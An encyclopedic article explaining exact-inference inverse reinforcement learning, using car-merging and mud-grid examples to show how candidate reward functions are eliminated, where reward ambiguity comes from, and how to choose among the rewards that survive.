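# Exact-inference inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward function by eliminating every candidate that does not make the observed behaviour optimal

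## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each step the agent might take, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. In IRL, an *observer* sees the behaviour of a human or machine, called the *demonstrator*, and tries to infer the reward function. A survey by Arora and Doshi (2018) defines the task as modelling another agent's preferences using its observed behaviour.

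Exact-inference IRL is the strictest version of inverse reinforcement learning. Assuming that the demonstrator acts perfectly, the observer rules out every candidate reward function under which some other behaviour would have been better, and keeps the rest as the answer. Researchers have used this rule to model machines that learn from demonstrations, and have also asked whether it describes people who watch a robot and try to guess what it will do next.

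### A car that has to merge

Suppose a self-driving car in the middle lane needs to move into the right lane, where another car is already driving. It can speed up and cut in ahead, or brake and merge behind. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) focus on cases like this in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including the car's position, direction and speed, and the other car's position. An *action* is what the car does next, such as a change in steering or acceleration. The *transitions*, or dynamics, determine which state follows a given state and action, either with certainty or with some probability. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, then the states, actions, transitions and reward together form a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of decisions made in sequence.

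A *trajectory* is one sequence of states and actions from start to end, such as one complete merge. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, including states the car never reaches. A passenger sees only trajectories. One merge shows what the car did for one particular gap and speed, and the passenger has to infer the rest of the policy.

The reward function assigns a number to each step, and the sum of those numbers along a trajectory is its *return*. Later rewards often count for less, in which case a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another interpretation of γ, in which the agent has a 1 − γ chance at every step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. Huang and colleagues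 set γ to 1 in their driving experiments, so a hard brake lowers the return by the same amount whether it comes early or late. A trajectory is *optimal* if no available trajectory has a higher return.

### Why the reward is a set of weights

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of what a driver cares about: keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and from pedestrians, driving at a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Although they can drive, they do not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. Listing these concerns is easier than deciding how much each matters relative to the others, such as exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs, an example from Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans* (The Gradient,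 2018).

The usual way to set this up is to take the list as known and the exchange rates as unknown. Each item becomes a *feature*, a number that anyone can compute from the state and action. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

$$R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \theta^\top \phi(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here φ is the list of feature values and θ is the list of weights. Because the reward is linear in the features, the return of a trajectory ξ has the same form, θ·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists the discounted total of each feature over the trajectory. Each trajectory can therefore be summarised by a few totals, and comparing two trajectories under a candidate θ takes only a few multiplications.

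Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward has two features, closeness to the other car and delay. Merging ahead scores 6 on closeness and 1 on delay, and merging behind scores 2 and 5. With weights of −4 and −1, merging ahead has a return of −25 and merging behind −13, so the best move is to brake and merge behind. With weights of −1 and −2, the returns are −8 and −12, so the best move is to cut in. Cutting in adds four units of closeness and saves four units of delay, so the best move depends only on which feature has the heavier penalty per unit. If the right lane were empty, closeness would not matter, and both sets of weights would produce much the same lane change. Huang and colleagues therefore treat an empty lane as an uninformative place to watch a car.

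A reward weight is meaningful only together with the scale of its feature. The car in Huang and colleagues' experiments has weights of −64 for closeness to the other car, −0.1 for squared acceleration, −1 for squared deviation from its initial speed, −0.1 for turning and −0.5 for distance from the goal. They describe this car as not overly cautious about keeping its distance, despite the large weight on closeness. They rescaled the other four features to run from 0 to 1 and treated closeness separately, so the −64 is not directly comparable with the other weights.

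Papers in this area tend to point out that the linear form costs no generality, since a feature can be as complicated as one likes. But the observer has to know the right features, because if the demonstrator cares about something that is not among them, no choice of weights will express it. Huang and colleagues assume that their human participants know the features, and leave the question of how a person and a robot come to agree on them to later work.

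### What the observer has and what the observer wants

The observer starts with the demonstrator's behaviour, given as one or more trajectories or sometimes as a complete policy. The observer also has the transitions, the discount factor, the features, and a set of candidate rewards, usually all the weight vectors within some bounds. The goal is to find the candidate, or the set of candidates, that accounts for the behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identify the assumption behind this inference, that the observed trajectory maximises the sum of rewards, and call it "demonstration by expert".

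The inferred reward depends on what is taken as given. A driver who brakes early may put a high weight on safety, or may put an ordinary weight on safety and believe the road is icy. An observer who does not know what transitions the driver expects cannot tell these apart. Rawat and Rust (2026) state the general point more formally in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: without further restrictions, a policy does not determine the reward, the beliefs about transitions and the discount factor behind it. Even with the transitions and discount factor fixed, the reward is rarely unique. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any observed behaviour, because it makes all behaviour optimal.

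Copying a demonstrator's actions directly, known as *behaviour cloning*, is easier than inferring a reward, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the two as rival approaches to imitation. But an inferred reward can carry over to new conditions. Abbeel and Ng point out that retracing an expert's path is useless on a highway because the traffic is different every time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also contrasts a reward with a cloned policy, which is tied to the dynamics of its training, but claims only that the reward transfers "in principle", since demonstrations from a single environment can leave it too loosely determined to carry over.

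Economists arrived at the same problem separately, for a similar reason, and call it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used those preferences to predict the effects of tax rates that Denmark had barely tried. In machine learning, the largest published application they know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. It improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

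### Prior, likelihood and posterior

An observer can be strict or lenient about whether a candidate reward function "accounts for" the behaviour, and probability can describe both kinds of observer. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) brought probability into the field, combining prior knowledge with evidence from the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions.

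Three quantities are involved. The *prior* is how probable the observer thinks each candidate is before seeing anything. The *likelihood* is how probable the observed behaviour would be if a given candidate were the true one. The *posterior* is how probable each candidate is afterwards, and the observer gets it by multiplying the other two and rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

$$P(\theta \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

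With several demonstrations, the observer multiplies in one likelihood for each.

The likelihood reflects the observer's assumptions about the demonstrator. The exact-inference rule assumes that the demonstrator never errs, so a candidate has a likelihood of 1 if it makes the observed trajectory optimal and 0 otherwise. An observer who allows for mistakes uses values in between. In the merging example, suppose there are three initially equally probable candidates and the car merges behind. The lenient observer in the last column uses likelihoods of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, which are also invented.

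| Weights on closeness and delay | Return if ahead | Return if behind | Prior | Posterior, exact rule | Posterior, lenient observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −1 | −25 | −13 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2, −1 | −13 | −9 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| −1, −2 | −8 | −12 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.11 |

The strict observer has eliminated the impatient car and cannot say which of the other two is more probable. The lenient observer still gives the impatient car about one chance in nine and considers the most cautious candidate the most probable. The strict observer's probability of zero for the impatient car is permanent, because further likelihoods can only multiply it. Even if the car cuts in sharply at the next five junctions, the strict observer cannot bring that candidate back, whereas an observer who never assigns a zero can.

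### A machine watching a person, and a person watching a machine

In most work on IRL, a machine observes a human demonstrator. A robot that helps someone in a kitchen needs to know what that person wants, and watching is one way to find out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues connect this to value alignment, the problem of getting a machine's objectives to match those of the people around it. They caution that a robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without adopting the goal of having coffee itself. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) describes a typical robot learner, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights, updates it with each human demonstration, and treats the demonstrations as only approximately optimal.

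Huang and colleagues reverse the roles, so that the observer is a passenger and the demonstrator is the car. A passenger who knows that the car weights safety far above speed will expect it to brake and merge behind, while one who doesn't know this may be frightened when it does. The passenger needs only a rough, intuitive sense of the car's trade-offs and doesn't have to be able to state the equation or its weights.

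The mathematics is the same whether a machine learns from a person or a person learns from a robot, but the assumption of perfection fails in different places. People are imperfect demonstrators because they get tired, misjudge gaps and change their minds, though the machine observing them can at least measure the state precisely and do the arithmetic. A robot demonstrator comes much closer to the assumption, because it often is maximising a reward function that somebody wrote down. The human observer is then more likely to fall short. A passenger in a robot car does not know the exact positions and speeds and, as Huang and colleagues note, cannot necessarily tell a perfectly optimal trajectory from one that is very slightly worse.

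Knowing the weights helps a human observer predict a car's behaviour only if the observer can also work out what a car with those weights would do next. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which selects robot demonstrations for human learners, explicitly assumes that people who have approximated the weights can deduce the robot's policy by planning.

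### How the rule got its name

Russell (1998) posed the inverse reinforcement learning problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set was too large to identify a single reward, a problem they called degeneracy, so they chose the reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals. Abbeel and Ng (2004) did not try to recover the true reward. Their algorithm instead guarantees a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's on the expert's own unknown reward.

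The elimination rule keeps every candidate that fits the observed behaviour, without choosing among them. Each demonstration can only remove candidates, so a teacher can measure progress by how much of the set is gone. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) therefore chooses the demonstrations that remove the most candidate weights. It builds on algorithmic teaching, which looks for the smallest sequence of examples that identifies a concept to a learner, and which had until then dealt only with classification. In the paper's opening example, a teacher wants an agent to reach a target by way of shaded green areas and can begin the demonstration from one of three places. The route from one start shows this preference clearly, the route from another shows only a preference between road lengths, and the route from the third shows no preference.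 *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later developed the same idea. Its intended uses include human teachers of robots and robots that communicate their intentions.

Cakmak and Lopes called their learner simply an IRL agent. The qualifier "exact-inference" came from Huang, Held, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. In a 2016 workshop abstract, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, they observed that earlier work had people teaching machines and assumed exact inference, and argued that people would not infer so exactly when they were the learners. The full paper of 2017 calls Cakmak and Lopes's learner "exact-inference IRL" and treats it as a special case within a wider family of models of human inference. Huang and colleagues call it a natural starting point, but object that it relies on people being able to judge perfectly, for any candidate reward, whether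 the trajectory they see is the best one possible.

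## The elimination rule and the rewards that survive it

In symbols, Huang and colleagues write the 0-or-1 likelihood of the exact-inference rule as

$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta^\top \phi(\xi) - \theta^\top \phi(\xi') \ge 0 \text{ for every available } \xi' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here ξ is the observed trajectory and ξ′ is any trajectory the demonstrator could have taken in the same environment. The likelihood is 0 if any ξ′ has a higher return than ξ, regardless of how much higher.

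Suppose the observer starts with N equally probable candidates, and M of them make the observed trajectory optimal. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives 1/N for each of those M and 0 for the rest, and rescaling turns each 1/N into 1/M. A uniform prior therefore leads to a uniform posterior over the surviving candidates. If the prior is not uniform, the surviving candidates keep their relative odds, so one that began twice as probable as another stays twice as probable while both survive.

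For several demonstrations, the product of the likelihoods equals 1 only if every factor is 1. The order of the demonstrations therefore does not affect which candidates survive, and repeating a demonstration changes nothing. A candidate eliminated by one demonstration stays eliminated, so the set of survivors never grows. Huang and colleagues rely on these properties when they choose demonstrations one at a time, since a trajectory shown late cannot eliminate more candidates than the same trajectory shown early.

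### One half-space for each alternative

The condition in the likelihood is equivalent to θ·(φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0. For a given pair of trajectories, the difference in brackets is a fixed list of numbers, so the weights that satisfy the inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, a region called a *half-space*. In the merging example, merging behind has feature totals of 2 for closeness and 5 for delay, and merging ahead has 6 and 1. The difference is (−4, 4), so a candidate survives only if its weight on delay is at least as large as its weight on closeness. Since both weights are negative, this means that it must penalise closeness at least as heavily as delay.

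Every other available trajectory adds a half-space, and the survivors are the weight vectors that lie in all of them. Because every boundary passes through the origin, multiplying a survivor by any positive number or adding two survivors gives another survivor. A set with these properties is a *convex cone*. With two weights, it is usually a wedge with its point at the origin.

An observer who knows the demonstrator's whole policy can work with a shorter list of inequalities. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A theorem of Ng and Russell shows that the policy π is optimal exactly when Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state and action, meaning that no single departure from the policy improves the return. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the theorem for a reward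 R that gives one number per state:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a is the matrix for taking action a in every state. The inverse matrix adds up discounted future visits to each state, so multiplying it by R gives the value of each state. The conditions are linear in the unknown R, so each one again defines a half-space of rewards. With d states and k actions, there are at most d(k − 1) conditions, however many policies exist. A passenger who has seen one merge knows the policy only in the states visited during that merge. For this case, Amin and Singh keep a reward if at least one policy that agrees with the observed trajectory is optimal under it.

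One name for the set of surviving rewards is the *behavioural equivalence class* of a policy or of a set of demonstrations. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this term, and researchers who teach people about robots have kept it. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) defines the class for a single demonstration by an inequality it calls the exact IRL equation. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same inequality, comparing the expected feature totals of the robot's policy with those of another policy from the same starting state. Both papers use this elimination rule to model human learners.

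Theorists more often speak of the *feasible reward set*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes it geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A reward is a direction, and the best policy for that reward is the point furthest in that direction. The feasible set contains every direction in which no other point lies further than the demonstrator's.

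### Two walks around a patch of mud

In a small invented example of the rule, an agent walks across a grid to a goal, and some of the cells are muddy. Its undiscounted return is −1 for each step and a further −w for each muddy cell it crosses. The observer knows all of this except the value of w, and considers the whole numbers from 0 to 6 equally likely. The true value is 3.

At place 1 the agent can reach the goal in three steps by crossing one mud cell, or in five steps on dry ground. It takes the dry route, which has a total penalty of 5, against 3 + w for the muddy one, so its choice is optimal only if w is at least 2. At place 2 the muddy route is the same, but the dry routes take seven or nine steps. The agent crosses the mud, which is optimal only if 3 + w is at most 7, so w is at most 4. Comparing the muddy route with the nine-step route gives w ≤ 6, which already follows from w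 ≤ 4.

| w | Cost of muddy route | Place 1: dry route costs 5 | Place 2: best dry route costs 7 | Posterior after place 1 | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | mud is better | mud is better | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | mud is better | mud is better | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | tie | mud is better | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 6 | dry is better | mud is better | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 7 | dry is better | tie | 1/5 | 1/3 |
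| 5 | 8 | dry is better | dry is better | 1/5 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | dry is better | dry is better | 1/5 | 0 |

The survivors are 2, 3 and 4, each with a probability of one third. An observer who saw place 2 first would have had 0 to 4 left after that demonstration and the same three values after both. The demonstration at place 1 sets a lower limit on w, and the one at place 2 sets an upper limit. If the agent had instead crossed the mud at place 1 and taken the seven-step route at place 2, w would have had to be both at most 2 and at least 4. No candidate would have survived, and the rescaling step would have divided zero by zero.

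The cone appears when the penalty for a step, a, can vary along with the penalty for a mud cell, b. Place 1 requires b ≥ 2a and place 2 requires b ≤ 4a, so the surviving rewards form a wedge between two lines through the origin. The example sets a to 1, which leaves the interval from 2 to 4 for b.

### Ties

Candidates 2 and 4 survive only because the likelihood uses "greater than or equal to", which allows ties. An agent with w = 2 would be indifferent between the two routes at place 1, and an agent with w = 4 would be indifferent between the muddy route and the seven-step route at place 2.

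Huang and colleagues' wording is less consistent than the formula. They write that a demonstration eliminates any objective function that "would not have produced exactly this trajectory when optimized". Read strictly, this removes 2 and 4, since an agent with either value might have taken another route, and leaves only the true value of 3. But in the next paragraph they describe the observer judging whether a trajectory is "the (or one of the)" global optima, which agrees with the formula.

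The difference hardly matters in their driving experiments because the weights vary continuously. If w could be any number from 0 to 6, ties would occur only at the two end points of the surviving interval, which would have zero probability. Ties are common in a grid with whole-number costs, and here they make up two of the three survivors.

The 0-or-1 values are not true probabilities of trajectories, because a candidate with two equally good routes gives each of them a 1. An observer can take a middle course by assuming that the agent breaks ties at random, which gives each route a probability of one half. In the mud example, the posteriors are then 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the true value is the most probable, but the others are not eliminated.

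Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that whether to keep candidates that survive on ties depends on how the demonstrator chooses among equally good options. They study a demonstrator that takes every optimal action some of the time. After watching it for long enough, an observer can conclude that an action it never takes is strictly worse, and can discard the candidates that survive on ties. A single walk past the mud is not enough to support that conclusion. The rest of this account follows the formula and keeps ties.

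### Rewards that no demonstration removes

More demonstrations would narrow down w, but some candidates, such as the reward of zero everywhere, survive any number of them. Amin and Singh point out that an agent with no preferences may do anything, including behaving exactly like an agent with a goal, so a method guaranteed to recognise the first agent would have to misjudge the second. They therefore count a method as successful if it identifies every reward that is not constant, and they accept any answer when the reward is constant.

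Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also does not change which behaviour is optimal. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles every return and keeps the ranking of trajectories the same. In Amin and Singh's setting, where the agent acts for ever and discounts the future, adding the same constant to every state's reward has no effect either. They give the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. To compare rewards, they subtract the lowest value and divide by the range.

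Adding a constant to the reward of every step can change which behaviour is optimal when the agent's choices affect how many steps it takes to finish. In the mud example, adding 1 to the reward of every step would cancel the penalty for walking, so the agent would take nine dry steps to avoid one mud cell.

A less obvious change to the reward is *potential-based shaping*. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

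$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When these extra terms are added up along a trajectory, each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount. Everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is zero at the goal, the return of every trajectory from a given start to the goal changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this kind of change preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except positive linear rescaling can make the agent behave suboptimally.

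Suppose the agent in the mud also earns 1 for every step towards the goal and loses 1 for every step away from it. Place 1 is three steps from the goal. The direct route earns a bonus of 3, and so does the five-step detour, which has four steps towards the goal and one away. The bonus does not affect the choice of route, so an observer cannot tell from any walk from place 1 to the goal whether the agent receives it.

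This ambiguity arises only if the observer's candidates include such rewards. The observer in the mud example considers only penalties for steps and mud, and no choice of w reproduces a bonus for progress. If the observer added progress as a third feature, its weight would remain completely undetermined, because every route from a given start to the goal has the same total progress. Amin and Singh consider rewards that depend only on the state, and they prove that rescaling such a reward and adding a constant to it are the only changes that leave behaviour the same in every environment.

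Rewards that also depend on the next state allow another change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. If an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, adding 1 to the reward for reaching one and subtracting 1 from the reward for reaching the other leaves the expected reward unchanged. A richer class of candidates can describe more kinds of preference, but it also contains more rewards that no observer could tell apart.

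### How more environments shrink the set

Amin and Singh call the ambiguity from constant rewards and rescaling *representational*, and argue that it is superficial because it concerns only how one writes a reward down. They call the remaining ambiguity *experimental*, because it arises when the demonstrator has not yet faced a choice that would distinguish the candidate rewards.

Experimental ambiguity can be very large in a single environment, even if the observer sees the complete optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues characterise it for a demonstrator that takes every optimal action some of the time. One can construct a reward that fits this policy by assigning any value to each state, setting the expected rewards of the optimal actions to produce those values, and giving every other action any expected reward low enough to keep it suboptimal. The observer can therefore tell which actions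 are best in each state, but not how much worse the others are. A noisily rational demonstrator, which makes worse errors less often, provides more information. If the observer knows its full policy and level of noise, the only remaining ambiguities are shaping and S′-redistribution.

Kim and colleagues prove that a further demonstration in the same environment always shrinks the feasible set if a perfect demonstrator takes an action in a state where no earlier demonstrator took it. Before that demonstration, the set includes a reward function that assigns the same positive reward to every state-action pair already demonstrated and zero to all others. This candidate makes all the earlier demonstrations optimal, but it is eliminated when an optimal demonstrator does something different. The result depends on letting the reward take any value for each state and action. When w is the only unknown,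 there is no such candidate to remove.

Changing the environment can distinguish candidate reward functions that the original environment cannot. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to a location x. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a smaller reward at another location y, which the agent collects when y lies on a shortest path to x. In a maze with different walls, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven. This shows that y has a reward and limits how large it can be relative to the reward at x.

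An experimenter who can build any environment can recover the reward of each of d states to within ε, up to representational ambiguity, in a number of experiments that grows only as log(d/ε). The procedure first finds the best and worst states by knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state of the pair. Each round tests up to d/2 pairs at once and halves the number of states still in contention.

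For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If it gambles, the state is worth no more than the gamble, and if it stays, the state is worth at least as much. The experimenter adjusts α each round to halve the range of possible rewards for every state in parallel. With 64 states, it takes about six rounds to find the best state, six more to find the worst, and ten rounds of gambles to narrow every other reward to about a thousandth of the full range.

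Real experimenters rarely have that much control, as Amin and Singh acknowledge, but even ordinary variation helps. In the mud example, a third place might have three mud cells on the direct route and a dry detour eight steps longer. The true agent would take the detour, because the mud penalty of 9 exceeds the penalty of 8 for the extra steps. This removes w = 2. At a fourth place with the same mud but a detour ten steps longer, the agent would go through the mud, which removes w = 4.

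### Choosing among the survivors

Without those extra demonstrations, the observer still has three candidates, which do not always predict the same behaviour. At the third place, an agent with w = 2 would cross the mud, while agents with w = 3 or 4 would stay dry. An observer who needs a single prediction, or a robot that has to act on what it inferred, needs some way to choose among the candidates.

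Ng and Russell measure how sharply each reward separates the observed policy from its rivals. In each state they take the gap between the chosen action and its best rival, add up the gaps, and subtract a penalty on the size of the rewards:

$$\sum_{s} \Big( \min_{a \neq \pi(s)} \big[\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - Q(s, a) \,\big] - \lambda\,|R(s)| \Big)$$

The observer maximises this over the feasible set, with upper and lower limits on the rewards. Without those limits, scaling up a reward could make the total arbitrarily large. As The Gradient explains, the penalty favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, and increasing λ makes the result simpler. If λ is too large, the best choice is the zero reward. Both criteria are heuristics, because nothing in the demonstrations shows that the demonstrator's preferences are strong or simple.

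In the mud example, a version of the first criterion for whole routes does not favour any surviving value of w. The chosen route is better by w − 2 at place 1 and by 4 − w at place 2, and these gaps add up to 2 whatever w is. Adding any penalty on w would then select 2, the smallest survivor. For several environments, Amin and Singh prefer to take each state's smallest gap across environments and then add these gaps over the states. If the two places count as one state in two environments, the smaller of w − 2 and 4 − w is largest at w = 3, which is the correct value here. They prefer this version for computational reasons, because the objective does not grow as they add environments.

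They also tested how well the original heuristic does with a single environment. Their simulated agent lived in a 10 by 10 maze in which one cell had a reward of 10, five cells had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They tried 100 random mazes and ten values of λ. Even the best combination had an average error of more than 5, over half the largest reward, on the cell it got most wrong. The heuristic was given the agent's full policy, so the error comes from the ambiguity of a single maze and not from a shortage of observations.

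Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways of acting on an ambiguous reward. An optimistic method plans with any surviving reward, a cautious method minimises the largest loss over all survivors, and a third method minimises the average loss. At the third place in the mud example, an optimistic observer who picked w = 2 would cross the mud. If the true value were 4, crossing would lose 4 units relative to staying dry. Staying dry loses at most 2 units relative to crossing, when w is 2, so the cautious method stays dry. The average loss is 5/3 for crossing and 2/3 for staying dry, so the averaging method also stays dry.

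The return is linear in the reward, so a route's average return under several rewards equals its return under their average. The observer can therefore average the surviving rewards once and plan with the result, which in the mud example means planning with w = 3. Lazzati and Metelli call this average the *centroid*.

The feasible set extends to infinity, so it has no average until someone puts limits on it. The common choice is to let each reward lie between −1 and 1 and treat all such rewards as equally probable. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this apparently neutral prior can favour some policies, because more of the permitted rewards make those policies optimal. The uniform prior in the mud example has the same problem. Before any demonstration, four of the seven candidates predict the dry route at place 1, two predict the muddy one, and one is a tie. If the observer had listed candidates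 from 0 to 3 in steps of one half, more of them would have predicted the muddy route than the dry one.

Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values of states and how far actions can fall short of the best one, choosing the limits so that every deterministic policy gets an equal share. For a perfect demonstrator, the centroid then gives a reward of 1 to the action taken in each visited state and 0 to every other action in that state. For a state that never appears in the data, their algorithm gives every action a reward of 1/A, where A is the number of actions.

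An agent that plans with this reward tries to repeat the demonstrated actions wherever it can. When they moved such an agent to a simulated grid where the arrow actions had reversed effects, it behaved much like a policy designed to match the demonstrator's mix of states and actions. The reward is a sensible default for an observer with no other information, but it contains nothing like a penalty for mud. The observer in the mud example can do better because it was given the right features and has only one number left to infer.

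Kim and colleagues suggest using a comparison policy that the observer believes to be much worse than the demonstrators. They select the feasible reward with the largest gap in return between the two. A constant reward gives no gap, so it is never selected when another feasible reward gives a positive one. This matters because they scale all rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, which excludes the zero reward but not the constant reward.

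### Two meanings of "exact"

Some of the literature uses "exact" for something other than elimination. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), describes a robot in a small grid with a dark blue goal, a light blue goal and some grey squares. One goal is worth 10 and the other 1, and the penalty for grey squares is either 10 or 0, so there are four candidate rewards. The true reward gives 10 for dark blue and penalizes grey squares. When the robot starts next to the light blue goal, it walks around the grey squares to reach the dark blue one.

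The elimination rule would leave only the true candidate after this single trajectory. If light blue were worth more, the robot would have stepped onto it, and if grey squares were free, it would have cut across them. Huang's observer in this example instead assigns each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. After the long walk, the observer's belief concentrates on the true reward, but the other three candidates still have some probability because an exponential is never zero.

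Huang nevertheless calls this an exact-inference model, because the observer perceives the trajectory and computes its return exactly, then updates completely on the result. "Exact" here describes only the observer's calculation, whereas in the 2017 paper it also means that the observer assumes the demonstrator always acts optimally. An observer who calculates perfectly but allows for the demonstrator's mistakes would still consider w = 1 possible after the dry walk at place 1, where the muddy route would have been better by only one unit. In what follows, exact inference means the 0-or-1 rule.

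## Why the observer must check global optimality

Under the exact-inference rule, one better alternative is enough to eliminate a candidate. To keep a candidate, the observer has to know that no alternative is better, so the comparisons must cover everything the demonstrator could have done. At place 1 in the mud example, an observer testing w = 1 only has to notice that the muddy route costs 4 and the dry one costs 5. An observer testing w = 3 has to know that the muddy route costs 6 and that no other route in the grid costs less than 5.

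The observer can check a candidate directly by computing the best available trajectory under it and comparing that trajectory's return with the observed one's. The candidate survives if the two returns are equal. Finding the best trajectory is the ordinary planning problem that the demonstrator also had to solve, but the observer has to solve it for each candidate in each environment. A passenger who considers a thousand sets of weights and watches five merges may have to solve up to five thousand planning problems.

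A planner can find the best return without listing every trajectory, by working backwards from the last step and recording the best return obtainable from each cell. With four actions, there are more than a million possible ten-step walks, but on a grid of 81 cells this method takes about 3,200 small calculations. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives a soft version of this recursion, which replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth function that approaches the maximum as the values grow.

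An observer who needs only one surviving candidate can also avoid planning for all of them. *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (Bulut and Ralphs, 2021) describes a procedure that corrects an initial guess at the weights. In the paper's small example, the observed choice has feature totals of (0, 3) and the initial guess is (2, −1).

1. Under (2, −1), the best alternative has totals of (3, 0) and a return of 6, against −3 for the observed choice. The procedure adds this comparison as a constraint and moves to the nearest weights that satisfy it, (0.5, 0.5).
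2. Under (0.5, 0.5), the best alternative is (3, 1), with a return of 2 against 1.5. With this second constraint, the nearest weights are (0.4, 0.6).
3. Under (0.4, 0.6), the best return available is 1.8, which the observed choice also achieves, so the procedure stops.

Two comparisons were enough, but finding them took three rounds of planning. A planner that missed (3, 1) in the second round would have stopped at (0.5, 0.5), which the exact rule eliminates.

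### What the observer has to know

To run this check, the observer must know the dynamics, the features, every option open to the demonstrator, and the exact trajectory. A mistake about any of them can produce a wrong answer that looks sound. Suppose an observer misreads the map at place 1 and counts the five-step detour as seven steps. The detour is then optimal only if w is at least 4. Place 2 requires w to be at most 4, so the observer becomes certain that w is 4, although its true value is 3.

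Measurement errors matter more in a continuous world. If a car's trajectory is the only optimum under its true weights, a trajectory that differs slightly in speed is slightly worse under those weights, so an observer who misjudges the speed by one per cent and applies the rule literally will eliminate the true candidate. Huang and colleagues note that a robot can have the exact trajectory and state, at least in kinesthetic teaching, where a person moves the robot's arm by hand. A person watching a robot has neither, and in the paper's user study people learned more from demonstrations chosen for one kind of less exact observer.

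The set of options is easy to get wrong because it depends on the demonstrator as well as the world. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, and so buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

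### Overlooked and imagined routes

An observer can leave out options the demonstrator had or include options it did not have, and under the exact rule these mistakes have different consequences. At place 2, an observer who overlooks the seven-step dry route compares the mud only with the nine-step one, and so concludes only that w is at most 6. This observer wrongly keeps 5 and 6, but also keeps the true value.

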